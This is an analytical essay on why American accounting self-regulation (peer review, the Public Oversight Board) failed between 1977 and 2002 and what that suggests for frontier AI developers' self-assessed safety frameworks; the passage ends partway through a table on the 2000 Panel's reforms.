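# Why accounting self-regulation collapsed, and what that predicts for AI developers' safety commitments

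## How auditors and AI developers came to police themselves

From 1977 to 2002, the accounting firms that audited American public companies regulated themselves. They inspected one another's work, ran their own disciplinary process and paid for a board of outsiders to oversee both. After the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, Congress replaced this system with a statutory regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been making similar promises to police themselves. Each publishes a policy on the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and mostly judges for itself whether it has followed that policy. Whether the auditors' failure helps predict how these promises will fare depends on why self-regulation failed, and the causes go back well before 1977.

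### What an audit is for

An audit is an outside accountant's examination of a company's financial statements, ending in a published opinion on whether they present the business fairly. The auditor tests a sample of transactions rather than all of them, checks the company's controls over its record-keeping, and seeks outside confirmation where that seems worthwhile. Shareholders, lenders and prospective investors rely on the opinion, though hardly any of them ever meet the auditor or see the books. The history of the PCAOB in the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* opens with the Supreme Court's 1984 description of auditing as a public watchdog function.

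A company chooses and pays its own auditor. Harold Williams chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates public companies' disclosures, when the accountants set up their system of self-regulation. In *Professional Self-Governance*, Williams (1978) wrote that the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence is that his pay and reappointment depend on the managers whose accounts he is judging. Independence here means freedom from financial and personal ties that would reward a favourable finding. An auditor hired by the client can be independent only to a degree.

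### Congress leaves auditing to the auditors

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress set out to make companies that sold securities to the public disclose their finances. One proposal would have sent government auditors to check the figures. Colonel Arthur Carter, managing partner of Haskins & Sells and president of New York's society of certified public accountants, opposed it before the Senate Banking and Currency Committee. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* recounts that Carter insisted public accountants were better equipped for the work than the average government agency. Senator Alben Barkley asked how these accountants related to the corporate controllers who had testified the day before, and Carter replied that the accountants audited the controllers. "Who audits you?" asked Barkley. "Our conscience,"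 said Carter. He did more than anyone else to talk the committee out of using government auditors.

Jeremy Wiesen, who went through the hearings for a commission set up by the accountants' own professional body, found no sign that Congress had deliberately chosen to rely on auditors' consciences. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) describes senators who knew little about auditing and did not much want to learn. They had to be told twice that 85 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. Carter's testimony had filled fewer than eight pages when the chairman remarked, "We would like to get through with this." A year later, when a government lawyer said he hoped for stronger federal regulation of accountants and a senator asked about licensing them, the chairman answered that the committee had enough to deal with. Wiesen also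 notes that the Securities Act of 1933 made accountants liable to investors for mere negligence, which may be part of why Congress lost interest in supervising them.

The SEC, which Congress created in 1934, had the legal power to set accounting standards but not the resources. A PCAOB board member, giving personal views in *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, dates the agency's retreat from the job to eighteen days after its first meeting, when it announced that it would use "moderation" in this area. In April 1938 the commissioners voted four to one to accept any accounting practice that had "substantial authoritative support", which in practice meant support among accountants. They also left the profession to set auditing standards, the rules on how to check the books.

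This was self-regulation, in which firms write, monitor and enforce their own rules, alone or through a body they fund. The alternative is statutory oversight, by a body whose powers, money and duties come from the law and do not depend on the firms' consent. American auditing after 1934 mixed the two, since the law required audits but auditors decided what an audit involved.

### McKesson & Robbins and Penn Central

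In December 1938 a fraud came to light at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud, and three of his brothers were helping him under other names. They used sham Canadian suppliers, a sham sales agent and a sham Montreal bank to document a nonexistent trade in crude drugs. The company's accounts for 1937 showed about $87 million of assets. Roughly $19 million of that was fictitious, nearly all of it recorded as inventory or money owed by customers. Price Waterhouse had audited Coster's businesses for fourteen years.

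The findings, which the SEC reprinted in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), help explain how so large a hole escaped notice. The auditors had not inspected the inventory or written to customers to confirm the debts. Many accountants regarded both steps as better practice, but the profession required neither. Coster or his comptroller had also appointed the auditors each year by letter, while the directors, with rare exceptions, took no part and never saw the terms. Price Waterhouse argued in its public defence, which the PCAOB speaker quotes at length, that management had instructed it to skip some of the procedures and that the company president, who turned out to be the chief conspirator, had set the scope of the audit.

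The excuse partly worked. The SEC criticised the auditors for a lack of vigilance but concluded that they had substantially done what the profession then considered mandatory, and it imposed no penalty. A firm could miss $19 million and still defend itself by citing rules its own profession had written. In 1939, while the inquiry was still running, the accountants adopted inventory checks and confirmation of debts as normal procedure. The SEC also wanted shareholders to elect the auditor, from nominations by a committee of directors who were not company officers. That would have addressed the underlying problem of who hires the auditor, but change was slow, and the New York Stock Exchange did not require its listed companies to have audit committees until mid-1978.

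The railroad company Penn Central failed in June 1970, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. According to the SEC Historical Society, SEC staff partly blamed accounting that put form over substance. This case is in some ways worse than McKesson, where Coster had deceived his auditors, because Penn Central's auditors, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., had the warning signs in their own working papers. When the SEC investigated that audit and four others by the same firm, it found that the auditors had accepted management's ingenious justifications without asking whether the resulting accounts reflected business reality. Better procedures might not have helped, because the auditors' failure was in how they used what they already knew.

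A fraud at Equity Funding Corporation followed, as did the discovery that many companies had bribed foreign officials with payments their auditors never caught. By 1976, Congressman John Moss and Senator Lee Metcalf were each leading a congressional inquiry.

In the *Summary of The Accounting Establishment* (1976), Metcalf's staff on the Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management reported that eight firms audited 92 percent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The same firms effectively controlled the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the membership body that wrote the auditing standards. The SEC had no procedure for checking the quality of audits. It had disciplined three of the eight firms, but less severely than small firms and individual accountants. The staff found "little evidence" that the big firms served the public or were independent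 of their clients in fact. They wanted the government itself to set accounting and auditing standards and inspect auditors' work, and to stop auditors from selling management advice.

The study reads as an indictment, and market share does not measure audit quality, but the study's account of who controlled what is harder to dismiss. The clients' managers chose the auditors, the auditors ran the body that wrote the standards, and the standards gave those managers wide discretion over how they reported their results.

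### The bargain of 1977

The AICPA responded in September 1977 by creating an SEC Practice Section for firms that audited public companies. Members would undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm inspected their quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board, made up of people from outside the profession and funded by the firms, would monitor the programme and comment on it. Charles Bowsher, the Board's last chairman, told the Senate in 2002 that the AICPA had built this system "as an alternative to legislation".

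Self-regulation suited nearly everyone. Accountants kept control of standards, inspection and discipline. Congress got reform without passing a law or paying for inspectors. Despite its staff's recommendations, Metcalf's subcommittee declared in November 1977 that it preferred action by the private sector in cooperation with the SEC. The SEC promised active oversight and regular progress reports.

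The first of these was the SEC's *Report to Congress on the Accounting Profession and the Commission's Oversight Role* (1978). The commissioners saw enough promise to let the experiment continue, though they were "not wholly satisfied". Membership of the Section was voluntary, and its power to punish was untested. The Public Oversight Board had no direct authority over the Section and had not asked for any; a committee of practising accountants held formal control. The SEC said it would reconsider its support if the Section ignored the Board or peer review fell short. That was a serious threat in the summer of 1978, when Congress had before it Moss's bill for a new self-regulatory organisation, modelled on the one for securities dealers. But the arrangement depended heavily on that threat, and nothing in it would keep the threat credible once Congress had turned to other things.

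### The warnings of Burton and Williams

John Burton, a Columbia professor and former SEC chief accountant, did not think the design could succeed. He told a House committee in 1978 that peer review was "likely to be seen as a process of mutual back scratching". He also thought it "highly doubtful" that a part-time board could effectively replace statutory regulation, either in fact or in the public's eyes. These quotations come from Bowsher, who read them to the Senate twenty-four years later and said Burton's warnings had come true.

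Williams gave a friendlier warning. In January 1978 he told the accountants that he had "very little desire" to preside over more regulation of their profession, but that it was not yet clear whether their programme would work. For it to succeed, he said, the Board would need able and independent members, enough time, staff and money, and freedom from interference. It would have to be willing to criticise in public, since publicity was the main source of its influence. Sanctions would have to apply to large firms as well as small ones, because Williams thought self-regulation was most likely to fail when serious problems surfaced at one or more major firms. He asked whether firms should review one another or whether a committee or the Board should direct the reviews. He also worried that excluding audits that were the subject of lawsuits "could place a major cloud" over the process.

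Burton thought the structure itself was flawed, so good people and good budgets would not have saved it. Williams thought it might have held if the profession had met his conditions. But the profession itself would decide whether to meet them, so his position is closer to Burton's than it first looks.

### The AI developers' version

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines "frontier" as covering any general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones in existence, so the systems that qualify change over time. In 2023, after several congressional hearings and a meeting with the President's officials at the White House, some of these developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Accountants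 had gone through a similar sequence decades earlier.

Such promises now mostly take the form of a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. For example, a developer might promise to tighten its security or add safeguards before release if tests suggest that a new model can give real help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. The developer writes the policy, runs or commissions the tests and decides what the results mean. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, though state law now backs some of them.

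There is a respectable case for letting developers take the lead. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. The SEC had defended privately set accounting standards since 1938 on much the same grounds, citing the private sector's expertise, greater resources and ability to spot new problems early. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they want the law to impose broad safety principles, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing compliance. This goes well beyond what the accountants conceded in 1977.

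The comparison is imperfect because an auditor examines someone else's accounts, while an AI developer testing its own model examines its own product. Carter made a similar distinction in 1933, when Barkley suggested that a company's controller was for practical purposes an auditor too. Carter replied that the controller was not independent, because he worked for the company and took orders from his superiors. By that test, a developer's in-house safety team are controllers, and only someone from outside could act as the auditor.

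The question, then, is which features of the accountants' arrangement made it fail, and whether AI developers' safety frameworks share them. The critics of 1976 to 1978 had already touched on six candidates:

- The regulated firms control the overseer.
- Inspectors depend on the firms they inspect.
- The firms control the rules.
- Sanctions are weak.
- Leniency pays.
- Failures stay hidden.

Some of these factors may have caused most of the damage in accounting, and others very little. AI developers may also differ from auditors in ways that matter more than any of these factors.

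## Peer review: accounting firms inspecting each other

Under the 1977 bargain, peer review took the place of government inspectors. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) puts the SEC Practice Section's membership at 1,230 firms. Each firm was reviewed every three years, which meant about 410 reviews in an average year. The 2000–01 review year had 368, of which 256 were at firms that audited public companies and 112 were at firms that did not.

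At first a firm could avoid review by staying out of the Section. Within three years the members audited about three quarters of the companies registered with the SEC, but hundreds of firms with public clients had not joined. These figures come from the Panel on Audit Effectiveness' *Report and Recommendations* (2000), which the Board commissioned at the SEC's request. Löhlein's *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (2016) describes how review became compulsory. Large firms favoured the requirement and small ones opposed it. The SEC threatened to start a government inspection programme if the profession kept refusing. AICPA members rejected the requirement once before accepting it in January 1988.

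### How a review worked

*The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) describes three ways an accounting firm could arrange its peer review. The firm could ask the AICPA to assemble a team from several firms, go through a private association of accounting firms, or hire another firm directly. In 914 of the 1,001 reviews studied, the firm hired its reviewer directly, which meant it chose and paid its own inspector.

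The AICPA barred two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had. A reviewing firm also needed an unqualified report from its own last review, and the Section's Peer Review Committee could reject a reviewer it thought unfit, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

The reviewers interviewed staff and read documents, chiefly a sample of the working papers in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. They assessed whether the firm's quality controls, its arrangements for getting audits right, were well designed and whether staff followed them. These controls included rules on financial ties to clients, as well as procedures for training and promoting staff, deciding which clients to accept, supervising audits and carrying out internal inspections. The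 reviewers also checked compliance with the Section's membership rules, such as the one requiring a second partner to review each public company's audit before the firm issued its opinion.

One opinion covered the whole firm, whether it had a single employee or more than 40,000. The Public Oversight Board pointed out that the opinion gave no assurance about any particular audit. Reviewers also normally left out audits involved in lawsuits, the exclusion that had worried Williams in 1978.

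The review ended with an exit conference, where the reviewers presented their findings to the firm's management. They then issued one of three reports: unmodified, modified if they had found serious weaknesses, or adverse if the weaknesses were very serious. They put lesser faults in a separate letter of comments, and the firm replied with a letter explaining what it would fix.

A firm could have several significant weaknesses and still receive an unmodified report. A weakness counted as significant if there was more than a remote possibility that the firm had failed to comply with professional auditing standards. In one case that Hilary and Lennox quote, the reviewer issued an unmodified report although several sets of financial statements lacked disclosures that accounting rules required. Adverse reports went to firms with worse problems, such as one where five of the six audits in the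 sample were substandard.

The papers then went to the staff of the Section or the Board. In 2000–01 the Board's staff attended 48 reviews of firms outside the Big Five (the five largest accounting firms). They examined all the working papers for another 99, and for 221 they read the report and a selection of the papers. Finally, the Peer Review Committee, made up of representatives of 18 member firms, decided whether to accept the report. A task force of the committee handled firms with fewer than 30 public clients. The committee placed each accepted report and both letters in a public file.

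The committee could also demand corrective action. The figures below combine the Board's last count with an earlier one that the Panel on Audit Effectiveness published.

| Corrective action | Year to June 1999 | Year to June 2001 | Since 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the firm's internal monitoring | 32 | 38 | 476 |
| Reviewer or committee member follows the firm's progress | 11 | 17 | 251 |
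| Outside consultant, for example to check financial statements before issue | 11 | 19 | 137 |
| Training in specified subjects | 4 | 21 | 92 (from July 1988) |
| Early repeat of the peer review | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Changes to the firm's quality control manual | 1 | 7 | 51 |

Every firm that faced such a demand after the 2000–01 reviews agreed to it. One firm with an adverse report on its 1999 review agreed to remedies but did not carry them out, and the Section expelled it in December 2001.

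### Did the reviews do any good?

The best defence of peer review starts from that table. A firm with poor controls got a list of its faults, and often a consultant or a follow-up visit. Over 23 years the committee ordered more than a thousand of these remedies. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness thought the Section had been successful and respected by the public in its early years, "due in no small part" to peer review. In 1996 the General Accounting Office looked at the review statistics and concluded that most firms auditing public companies now had effective quality control programmes.

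A count of remedies does not show that audits got better, and the 1996 conclusion relied on the reviewers' own verdicts. Still, the committee does not seem to have been winding down. It ordered 103 major corrective actions in the year to June 2001, up from 60 two years earlier. Whether it was becoming stricter or the firms were getting worse, the reviews were finding faults.

Hilary and Lennox tested whether peer review reports were informative. They took the latest report on each of 1,001 firms, issued between 1997 and 2003, and counted the public-company clients each firm gained and lost over the following twelve months. They left out clients that the firm itself had dropped. If the reports contained no useful information, a bad one should not have affected how many clients a firm gained or lost.

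| Report | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

The differences remain after controlling for firm size, pending lawsuits and earlier changes in clients. Hilary and Lennox also found no link between the reports and client changes in the year before publication, which is evidence against the idea that clients already knew which firms were bad and merely happened to leave when the report came out. They also sorted the weaknesses by whether a client could have noticed them beforehand, a somewhat subjective exercise, and found that only those clients could not have noticed were associated with later client losses.

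These effects involve a small number of firms. Three quarters of the sample had no net change in clients, and the bottom row of the table is based on 41 firms. A client's choice of auditor also reflects what the client believes about audit quality. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, distinguish this perceived quality from actual quality.

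Hilary and Lennox tested whether peer review reports reflected firms' actual audit quality. Thirty-three firms in their sample had clients against which the SEC had taken action over materially misleading accounts from before the review. Firms with no reported weaknesses were significantly less likely to be among the 33. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that the PCAOB, the regulator that replaced peer review, used the reports to pick out weaker firms for its first inspections.

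Löhlein reviewed 47 studies of peer review and the inspections that followed it, and concluded that both are associated with better audits, though the studies conflict on several points. People outside the profession did not seem to find the reports very useful for making decisions. This is consistent with a survey cited by Hilary and Lennox, in which 28 percent of audit committees had looked at the peer review report before choosing an auditor. A minority of clients paying attention to the reports would be enough to produce Hilary and Lennox's result.

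Burton's prediction of "mutual back scratching" was too strong for the programme as a whole. More than half the firms had at least one significant weakness put on the public record, and a firm could lose business over a bad report.

### Who was strict with whom

In the firm-on-firm reviews, Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave more favourable opinions to firms they did not compete with. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if they were within 50 or 150 miles of each other, depending on the test. A local firm that stood to lose clients over a bad report could therefore expect a gentler one if it hired a reviewer from further away. Teams appointed by the AICPA were also harsher, though the sample included only 14 of them.

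Hilary and Lennox read the firms' letters of response and found none that disputed the review, which suggests that the weaknesses were real and that competitors had not been unfairly harsh. Because firms chose their reviewers, some of the pattern may come from which firms chose whom. But the pattern is also what one would expect if reviewers were more lenient when they had less reason to be tough.

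By this reasoning, the largest firms should have had the toughest reviews, because they all competed with one another. The study included too few large firms to settle this. Only seven were national firms, and the median firm had 25 staff and one public client. Hilary and Lennox excluded Andersen because its review finished as the Enron scandal was breaking. Their evidence that peer review worked comes mostly from small firms, while the Big Five audited about three quarters of American public companies.

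There is reason to expect a different result among the largest firms. In the last review cycle, Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen, KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young, and Ernst & Young reviewed McGladrey & Pullen. Banning two firms from reviewing each other does little to prevent leniency in a group this small, because every reviewer knows that another member will soon be reading its own files.

In the 2001–02 cycle, Ernst & Young issued a modified report on McGladrey, one of the eight largest firms. McGladrey had recently merged with other practices and had not checked some of their work thoroughly enough before it went out, so certain audits, none of them of public companies, fell short of professional standards. Critics of the system often said that no major firm had ever received a qualified or adverse report. The McGladrey report contradicts that claim if "major" includes the eight largest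 firms, but nothing in the Board's final report contradicts it if "major" means the Big Five. PricewaterhouseCoopers, Ernst & Young and Andersen had full reviews in the last two cycles, and all three received unmodified reports.

In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules, of varying seriousness. Although peer reviewers had to evaluate independence, the firm's review later that year ended in an unmodified report with a letter of comments. PricewaterhouseCoopers may have fixed its controls by then, but reviewers seldom faulted firms over independence. Of the 1,125 weaknesses that Hilary and Lennox counted, 707 concerned the way firms carried out audits, 56 concerned independence and 10 concerned the choice of clients.

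Loose standards made it easier for reviewers to be lenient. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness thought the profession's quality control standards were so broad that a firm with weaker practices could still get an unqualified report. It asked for more specific standards, especially for the largest firms. The GAO reported in 2002 that an AICPA task force had tentatively decided to put the detail in an accompanying guide instead of the standards themselves.

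### Deloitte's review of Andersen

In November 2001 Deloitte had nearly finished its review of Andersen. Less than a week before the scheduled exit conference, Enron announced it would restate its audited accounts for the previous four years, along with its unaudited figures for the first half of 2001. Lawsuits over Andersen's audits soon followed.

Deloitte decided to do more work, and Andersen also asked it to. Deloitte's sample had not included the Houston office, which was mainly responsible for the Enron audit, so the reviewers now examined a selection of that office's other audits. They also reviewed Andersen's policies, training and guidance on the subjects of the restatement, including special purpose entities (separate companies set up to hold particular assets or debts), energy trading contracts, dealings with related parties and errors that auditors had agreed to let stand. Then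 they checked how auditors had handled these subjects on a sample of engagements in Houston and three other offices.

The peer reviewers did not examine the Enron audits because those were in litigation. A separate committee that investigated alleged audit failures was to consider them later.

The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing this review, compared with just over 400 on Ernst & Young's and about 300 on McGladrey's. They went through Deloitte's plans, working papers and findings, visited most of the offices under review while the reviewers were there, and attended the exit conferences. Deloitte issued an unmodified report with a letter of comments, and the Board records that its staff agreed with both.

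Deloitte's reviewers extended their work, went to the right office and looked at the right subjects, with the overseer's staff present. Deloitte may even have been correct that Andersen's controls, taken across a very large firm, met the profession's standards. But investors needed to know whether the auditors had stood up to Enron, and the procedure kept the reviewers from seeing the only papers that could have shown this.

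When a large public company's accounts collapse, investors sue, so excluding audits under litigation removed from the sample those most likely to have gone badly wrong. Hilary and Lennox found that firms facing lawsuits still received somewhat worse reports even though reviewers could not look at the disputed audits, which means that problems often showed up elsewhere in a firm's work. The link is weaker in firm-on-firm reviews alone. One bad audit is probably evidence about the rest in a practice with a dozen clients, but a firm with thousands of clients can produce a disastrous audit alongside many competent ones.

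### Whose client was the reviewer?

A year before Enron's restatement, the Panel on Audit Effectiveness proposed that the Section tell reviewers that their primary client was the Public Oversight Board, as the public's representative, not the firm they were inspecting. The Panel hoped reviewers would then involve the Board from the start and keep it informed as problems emerged.

The Peer Review Committee refused, saying that it, not the Board, ran the programme. It accepted a milder idea from a task force of the Section and had reviewers address their reports to the committee as well as to the reviewed firm. The task force compared the committee to a company's audit committee. The comparison is weak because an audit committee is useful when its members come from outside the management it oversees, and the Peer Review Committee's members came from the firms under review. The Panel told the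 GAO that addressing reports to the committee did not satisfy the intent of its recommendation.

The Board's staff became more involved in the largest firms' reviews after the Panel's report, but reviewers still sometimes discussed their preliminary findings with the auditors concerned before the staff took part. Some reviewed firms also saw draft reports before the Board did, which gave them a chance to argue over the wording of reports they had paid for before the Board had seen it.

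By 2002 the Public Oversight Board had published conflicting assessments of peer review. The main text of its final report says that peer review "continues to contribute to improvements" in firms' controls and in auditing. A policy paper printed in the same volume says the process had come to seem ineffective at both finding and fixing problems, and had lost credibility because people saw it as "clubby". The SEC's annual reports had said in some earlier years whether peer review improved firms' controls, but those for 2000 and 2001 did not.

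The two views are compatible if one applies to small firms and the other to large ones, and the Board's reform proposals made roughly that distinction. The Board wanted to abolish peer review for firms auditing more than 100 public companies a year. Employees of a new independent institute would instead inspect those firms annually and could examine any part of their work. Smaller firms would continue to inspect one another, but the institute would choose the reviewer, pay for the review and receive the report as the client.

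## The Public Oversight Board and its lack of money and power

In January 2002, the members of the Public Oversight Board voted unanimously to disband. They had spent two years trying to carry out one special review of the largest firms, but first the SEC Practice Section would not pay for it, and then the firms did not supply the documents. In March, in one of its last acts, the board put forward its plan for an independent inspectorate.

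### What the Board could and could not do

The Board was quite independent in some ways. It set its own budget, hired its own staff and chose its own members, who tended to be eminent. John McCloy, the first chairman, had been American high commissioner in Germany, and Melvin Laird, who served for 17 years, was a former defence secretary. Charles Bowsher, chairman from 1999, had run the GAO for 15 years, but before that he had been a partner at Arthur Andersen.

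The Board also had good access. Its staff checked peer reviews, sat in on the Section's committees and took part in their discussions, and the Board could publish its opinions. The SEC wrote in 1980 that the Board should act as the "conscience and critic" of self-regulation, but the Board could do little more than criticize.

The Public Oversight Board could not subpoena witnesses or documents, fine a firm, or write standards. It also could not expel a firm, which was up to the Section's executive committee. Until February 2001 it did not oversee the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board, where eight of the fifteen members came from the eight largest accounting firms. After that, a member of the Public Oversight Board and some of its staff attended the Auditing Standards Board's meetings and could speak at them.

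The Board could set its own budget, but it depended on firms to fund it through the dues they paid to the Section. The GAO reported that the Board's budget grew from $2.5 million in 1999 to $3.5 million in 2002, and its staff from six to thirteen. Even the larger budget was only about $200 for each of the 17,000 public companies that the Section's members audited.

### What happened when investors sued an auditor

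The audits that peer reviewers skipped because of lawsuits went to the Quality Control Inquiry Committee, which the Section set up in 1979 and staffed with volunteer accountants. A member firm had thirty days to report any lawsuit alleging that it had mishandled the audit of a public company. The committee read the complaint, the company's accounts and other public documents. If it had questions, a small task force met the firm's representatives to discuss how the auditors had dealt with the disputed areas.

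Those representatives had reviewed the audit afterwards. The committee did not meet the auditors who had done the work and only occasionally looked at their working papers, as the Public Oversight Board acknowledged in its final report.

The committee examined whether the allegations pointed to a fault in the firm's quality controls or in professional standards. It never tried to decide whether the audit itself had failed. The Public Oversight Board explained why in *In the Public Interest* (1993), a special report on the profession's troubles. Working papers cannot show what an auditor did not know, or whether he missed something through carelessness or because the client had forged the invoices. An investigator usually needs the client's records and its employees' testimony to find out, and a committee without subpoena power was unlikely to get either from people with something to hide.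 The Board also thought that ruling on the audit would duplicate the work of the courts, the SEC, state licensing boards and the AICPA's own ethics staff.

The argument about evidence is sound, although it could equally have supported giving the committee subpoena power. The argument about duplication is weaker. In the same report, the Board complained that accounting firms often settled lawsuits because fighting them cost so much, and a settlement usually ends a case without a ruling on the audit. The AICPA's ethics staff also waited for the lawsuits to end before investigating.

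Firms also had a reason to tell the committee as little as possible. No law protected its files, so investors suing a firm could subpoena whatever the firm had given the committee. Shaun O'Malley, a former chairman of Price Waterhouse who had led the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, told the Senate in 2002 that fear of such disclosure had hampered the whole system.

Between July 2000 and March 2002 the committee opened 96 cases and closed 95, seven after reading the documents and 88 after meeting the firm. The table combines the Board's figures for those 21 months and shows them beside its totals since the committee began.

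| Action | July 2000 to March 2002 | Since November 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Special review, wider peer review or inspection of other work by the firm | 9 | 85 |
| Firm took suitable corrective measures | 17 | 152 |
| Committee asked AICPA technical bodies to consider changing standards or guidance | 4 | 54 |
| Committee asked for an alert to practitioners | 2 | 28 |
| AICPA opened an ethics case on senior auditors | 27 | 96 |
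| Total | 59 | 415 |

Since one case could lead to several actions, at least a third of the recently closed cases seem to have led to none. Many of the lawsuits may have been weak. But the committee also had a database of 177 cases closed since late 1997, and it saw signs of management fraud in 65 of them. Clients had apparently deceived their auditors in many of these 65 cases, but the committee still questioned whether the auditors had done an adequate job in 34 of them.

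The committee depended on the firms' cooperation, which was uneven. One Big Five firm reported a number of cases late. Another sent people so poorly prepared that the committee needed extra meetings. Both firms took steps to improve after the committee complained. By spring 2002 the committee had analysed the Enron lawsuits and planned to meet Andersen at some future date.

The AICPA's Professional Ethics Division was responsible for investigating individual auditors. It waited until litigation had ended, arguing that its files had no legal protection and that starting earlier would be unfair to the auditor. The GAO found that this delay generally lasted two or three years. The investigation itself had then taken another 18 months on average, which the Division hoped to cut to between 11 and 14 months.

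The Division's heaviest penalty was expulsion from the AICPA, because only a state board could revoke a licence. Officials from the state boards' national association told the GAO that neither the AICPA nor the SEC freely shared information with the boards. Dave Cotton, a member of an AICPA ethics subcommittee, wrote in January 2002 that accountants who had broken professional standards were usually ordered to take more classes.

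The Section did tighten one rule. From January 2001, while an ethics case was on hold because of litigation, the firm had to dismiss or retire the partner, take him off public company audits, or put him under extra supervision for at least a year. The Board and the Section told the GAO that these options effectively ended careers, but that is hard to believe of extra supervision. By March 2002 the rule had applied to three of 23 cases. One firm had removed its auditor from public company work, one had chosen supervision, and one had not yet decided.

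### Two decades of criticism

In the 1980s a wave of failures among savings and loans (lenders that specialised in mortgages) and other financial institutions led to congressional hearings on auditing. Congress eventually responded with two laws that gave auditors more duties but didn't change how the profession regulated itself. The first, in 1991, required them to report on financial controls at larger banks. The second, in 1995, required them to notify the SEC of a client's serious illegal acts if the client's managers and directors failed to deal with them.

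The Public Oversight Board wrote its 1993 report after several accounting firms asked it to support limits on their legal liability. It agreed and urged Congress to make each defendant pay only for its own share of investors' losses. But it also described "signs of failing public confidence" in auditors and wrote that self-regulation "can and must do more than it does now".

Even so, it called peer review a success. Its best evidence was that 25 percent of the roughly 300 firms reviewed for the first time in 1991 had significantly flawed quality controls, compared with 7 percent of firms that had been reviewed before. Reviews may well have caused some of that difference. However, most of the newcomers had joined the Section only because the AICPA made them, and firms that stay out of an inspection programme for a decade may be worse to begin with.

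The Board also rejected two models for a new regulator. One was the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' self-regulatory body. An accounting firm had suggested copying it in 1985, and a senior GAO official suggested it again in 1992. The Board replied that a typical case against a broker took a few hours, whereas a recent trial of an accounting firm in Arizona had lasted eleven months.

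The Board had more sympathy for the other model, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents so that others can avoid repeating them. But people nearly always dispute whether an audit has failed, which they don't do with a plane crash. Federal law also generally kept the crash investigators' conclusions out of court, a protection auditors lacked. So the Public Oversight Board settled for asking firms to analyse their own disputed audits and pass the lessons on to the Quality Control Inquiry Committee.

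The SEC did not always adopt the Board's proposals, even when the accountants supported them. In the same 1993 report, the Board proposed that public companies report each year on their internal financial controls and that auditors check those reports. The AICPA endorsed the idea within three months and the GAO supported it in 1996, but the SEC had still not required it in 2002.

The system survived this much criticism partly because the SEC and the Public Oversight Board, which were best placed to condemn it, kept vouching for it. The SEC had praised peer review in its annual reports since 1983, and the Board's opinion carried weight with members of Congress who might have sought reform. Looking back in 2002, the Board thought that the AICPA and the firms had been responsive for many years. It dated the trouble to the late 1990s, when the firms were selling their audit clients many other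 services and the SEC began to question whether such auditors were still independent.

### The reviews that never happened

On 9 December 1999 Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, asked the Board to check whether firms were complying with the independence rules, and the Board agreed on 21 December. On 6 January 2000 the SEC announced more than 8,000 violations at PricewaterhouseCoopers. The total does not show how many could have affected an audit, but the firm had undergone peer reviews like the others, and people began to wonder what a similar search would find at the rest of the Big Five.

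The Board started preparing its reviews that month. On 3 May the SEC Practice Section told the Board it would not pay for the reviews, and the work stopped. Laird called this "the worst incident in my 17 years" on the Board. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, said it raised serious questions about the profession's commitment to self-regulation.

In 1978 the SEC warned that it would reconsider its support for self-regulation if the Section ignored the Board. But after the Section blocked a review that the SEC had requested, the SEC agreed with the Big Five in June 2000 that the Board would carry out more limited reviews instead.

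Turner formally asked for these substitutes on 10 October, and the Board began work in November. In July 2001 it asked the firms for documents. It then sent them detailed plans for testing the design of their independence controls, and later sent plans for testing whether the controls worked. It also tried to negotiate a confidentiality agreement, but by mid-January 2002 it had neither the agreement nor the documents.

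The Public Oversight Board blamed "some of the firms" for the delay and noted that several of the Big Five had supported it during the dispute over its charter. Fear of lawsuits might explain why a firm would not release documents without a confidentiality agreement. The reason six months of talks produced no agreement is less clear, since the firms had already accepted the reviews in principle. In March 2002, more than two years after Turner's first letter, the SEC announced its own plans for completing the reviews.

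### The Panel's reforms and the $5.2 million cap

The Board had operated under its own bylaws since 1977, so during the same period it was trying to obtain a formal charter. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness made such a charter a central recommendation in August 2000. The Panel found the self-regulatory system poorly coordinated, short of public representatives and slow to impose discipline. It hoped to fix much of this by strengthening the Board. It also recognised that investigators needed legal protection for their files, but saw little chance that Congress would provide it.

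The GAO checked what had come of the Panel's proposals and published its findings in May 2002. These were the main results for the Board's authority:

| The Panel's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Board alone decides its budget, and the profession must pay | The charter capped the budget at $5.2 million a year |
| The Board may order special reviews | The charter allowed this after consultation with the Section |
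| The Board oversees the setting of auditing standards | The charter granted this |
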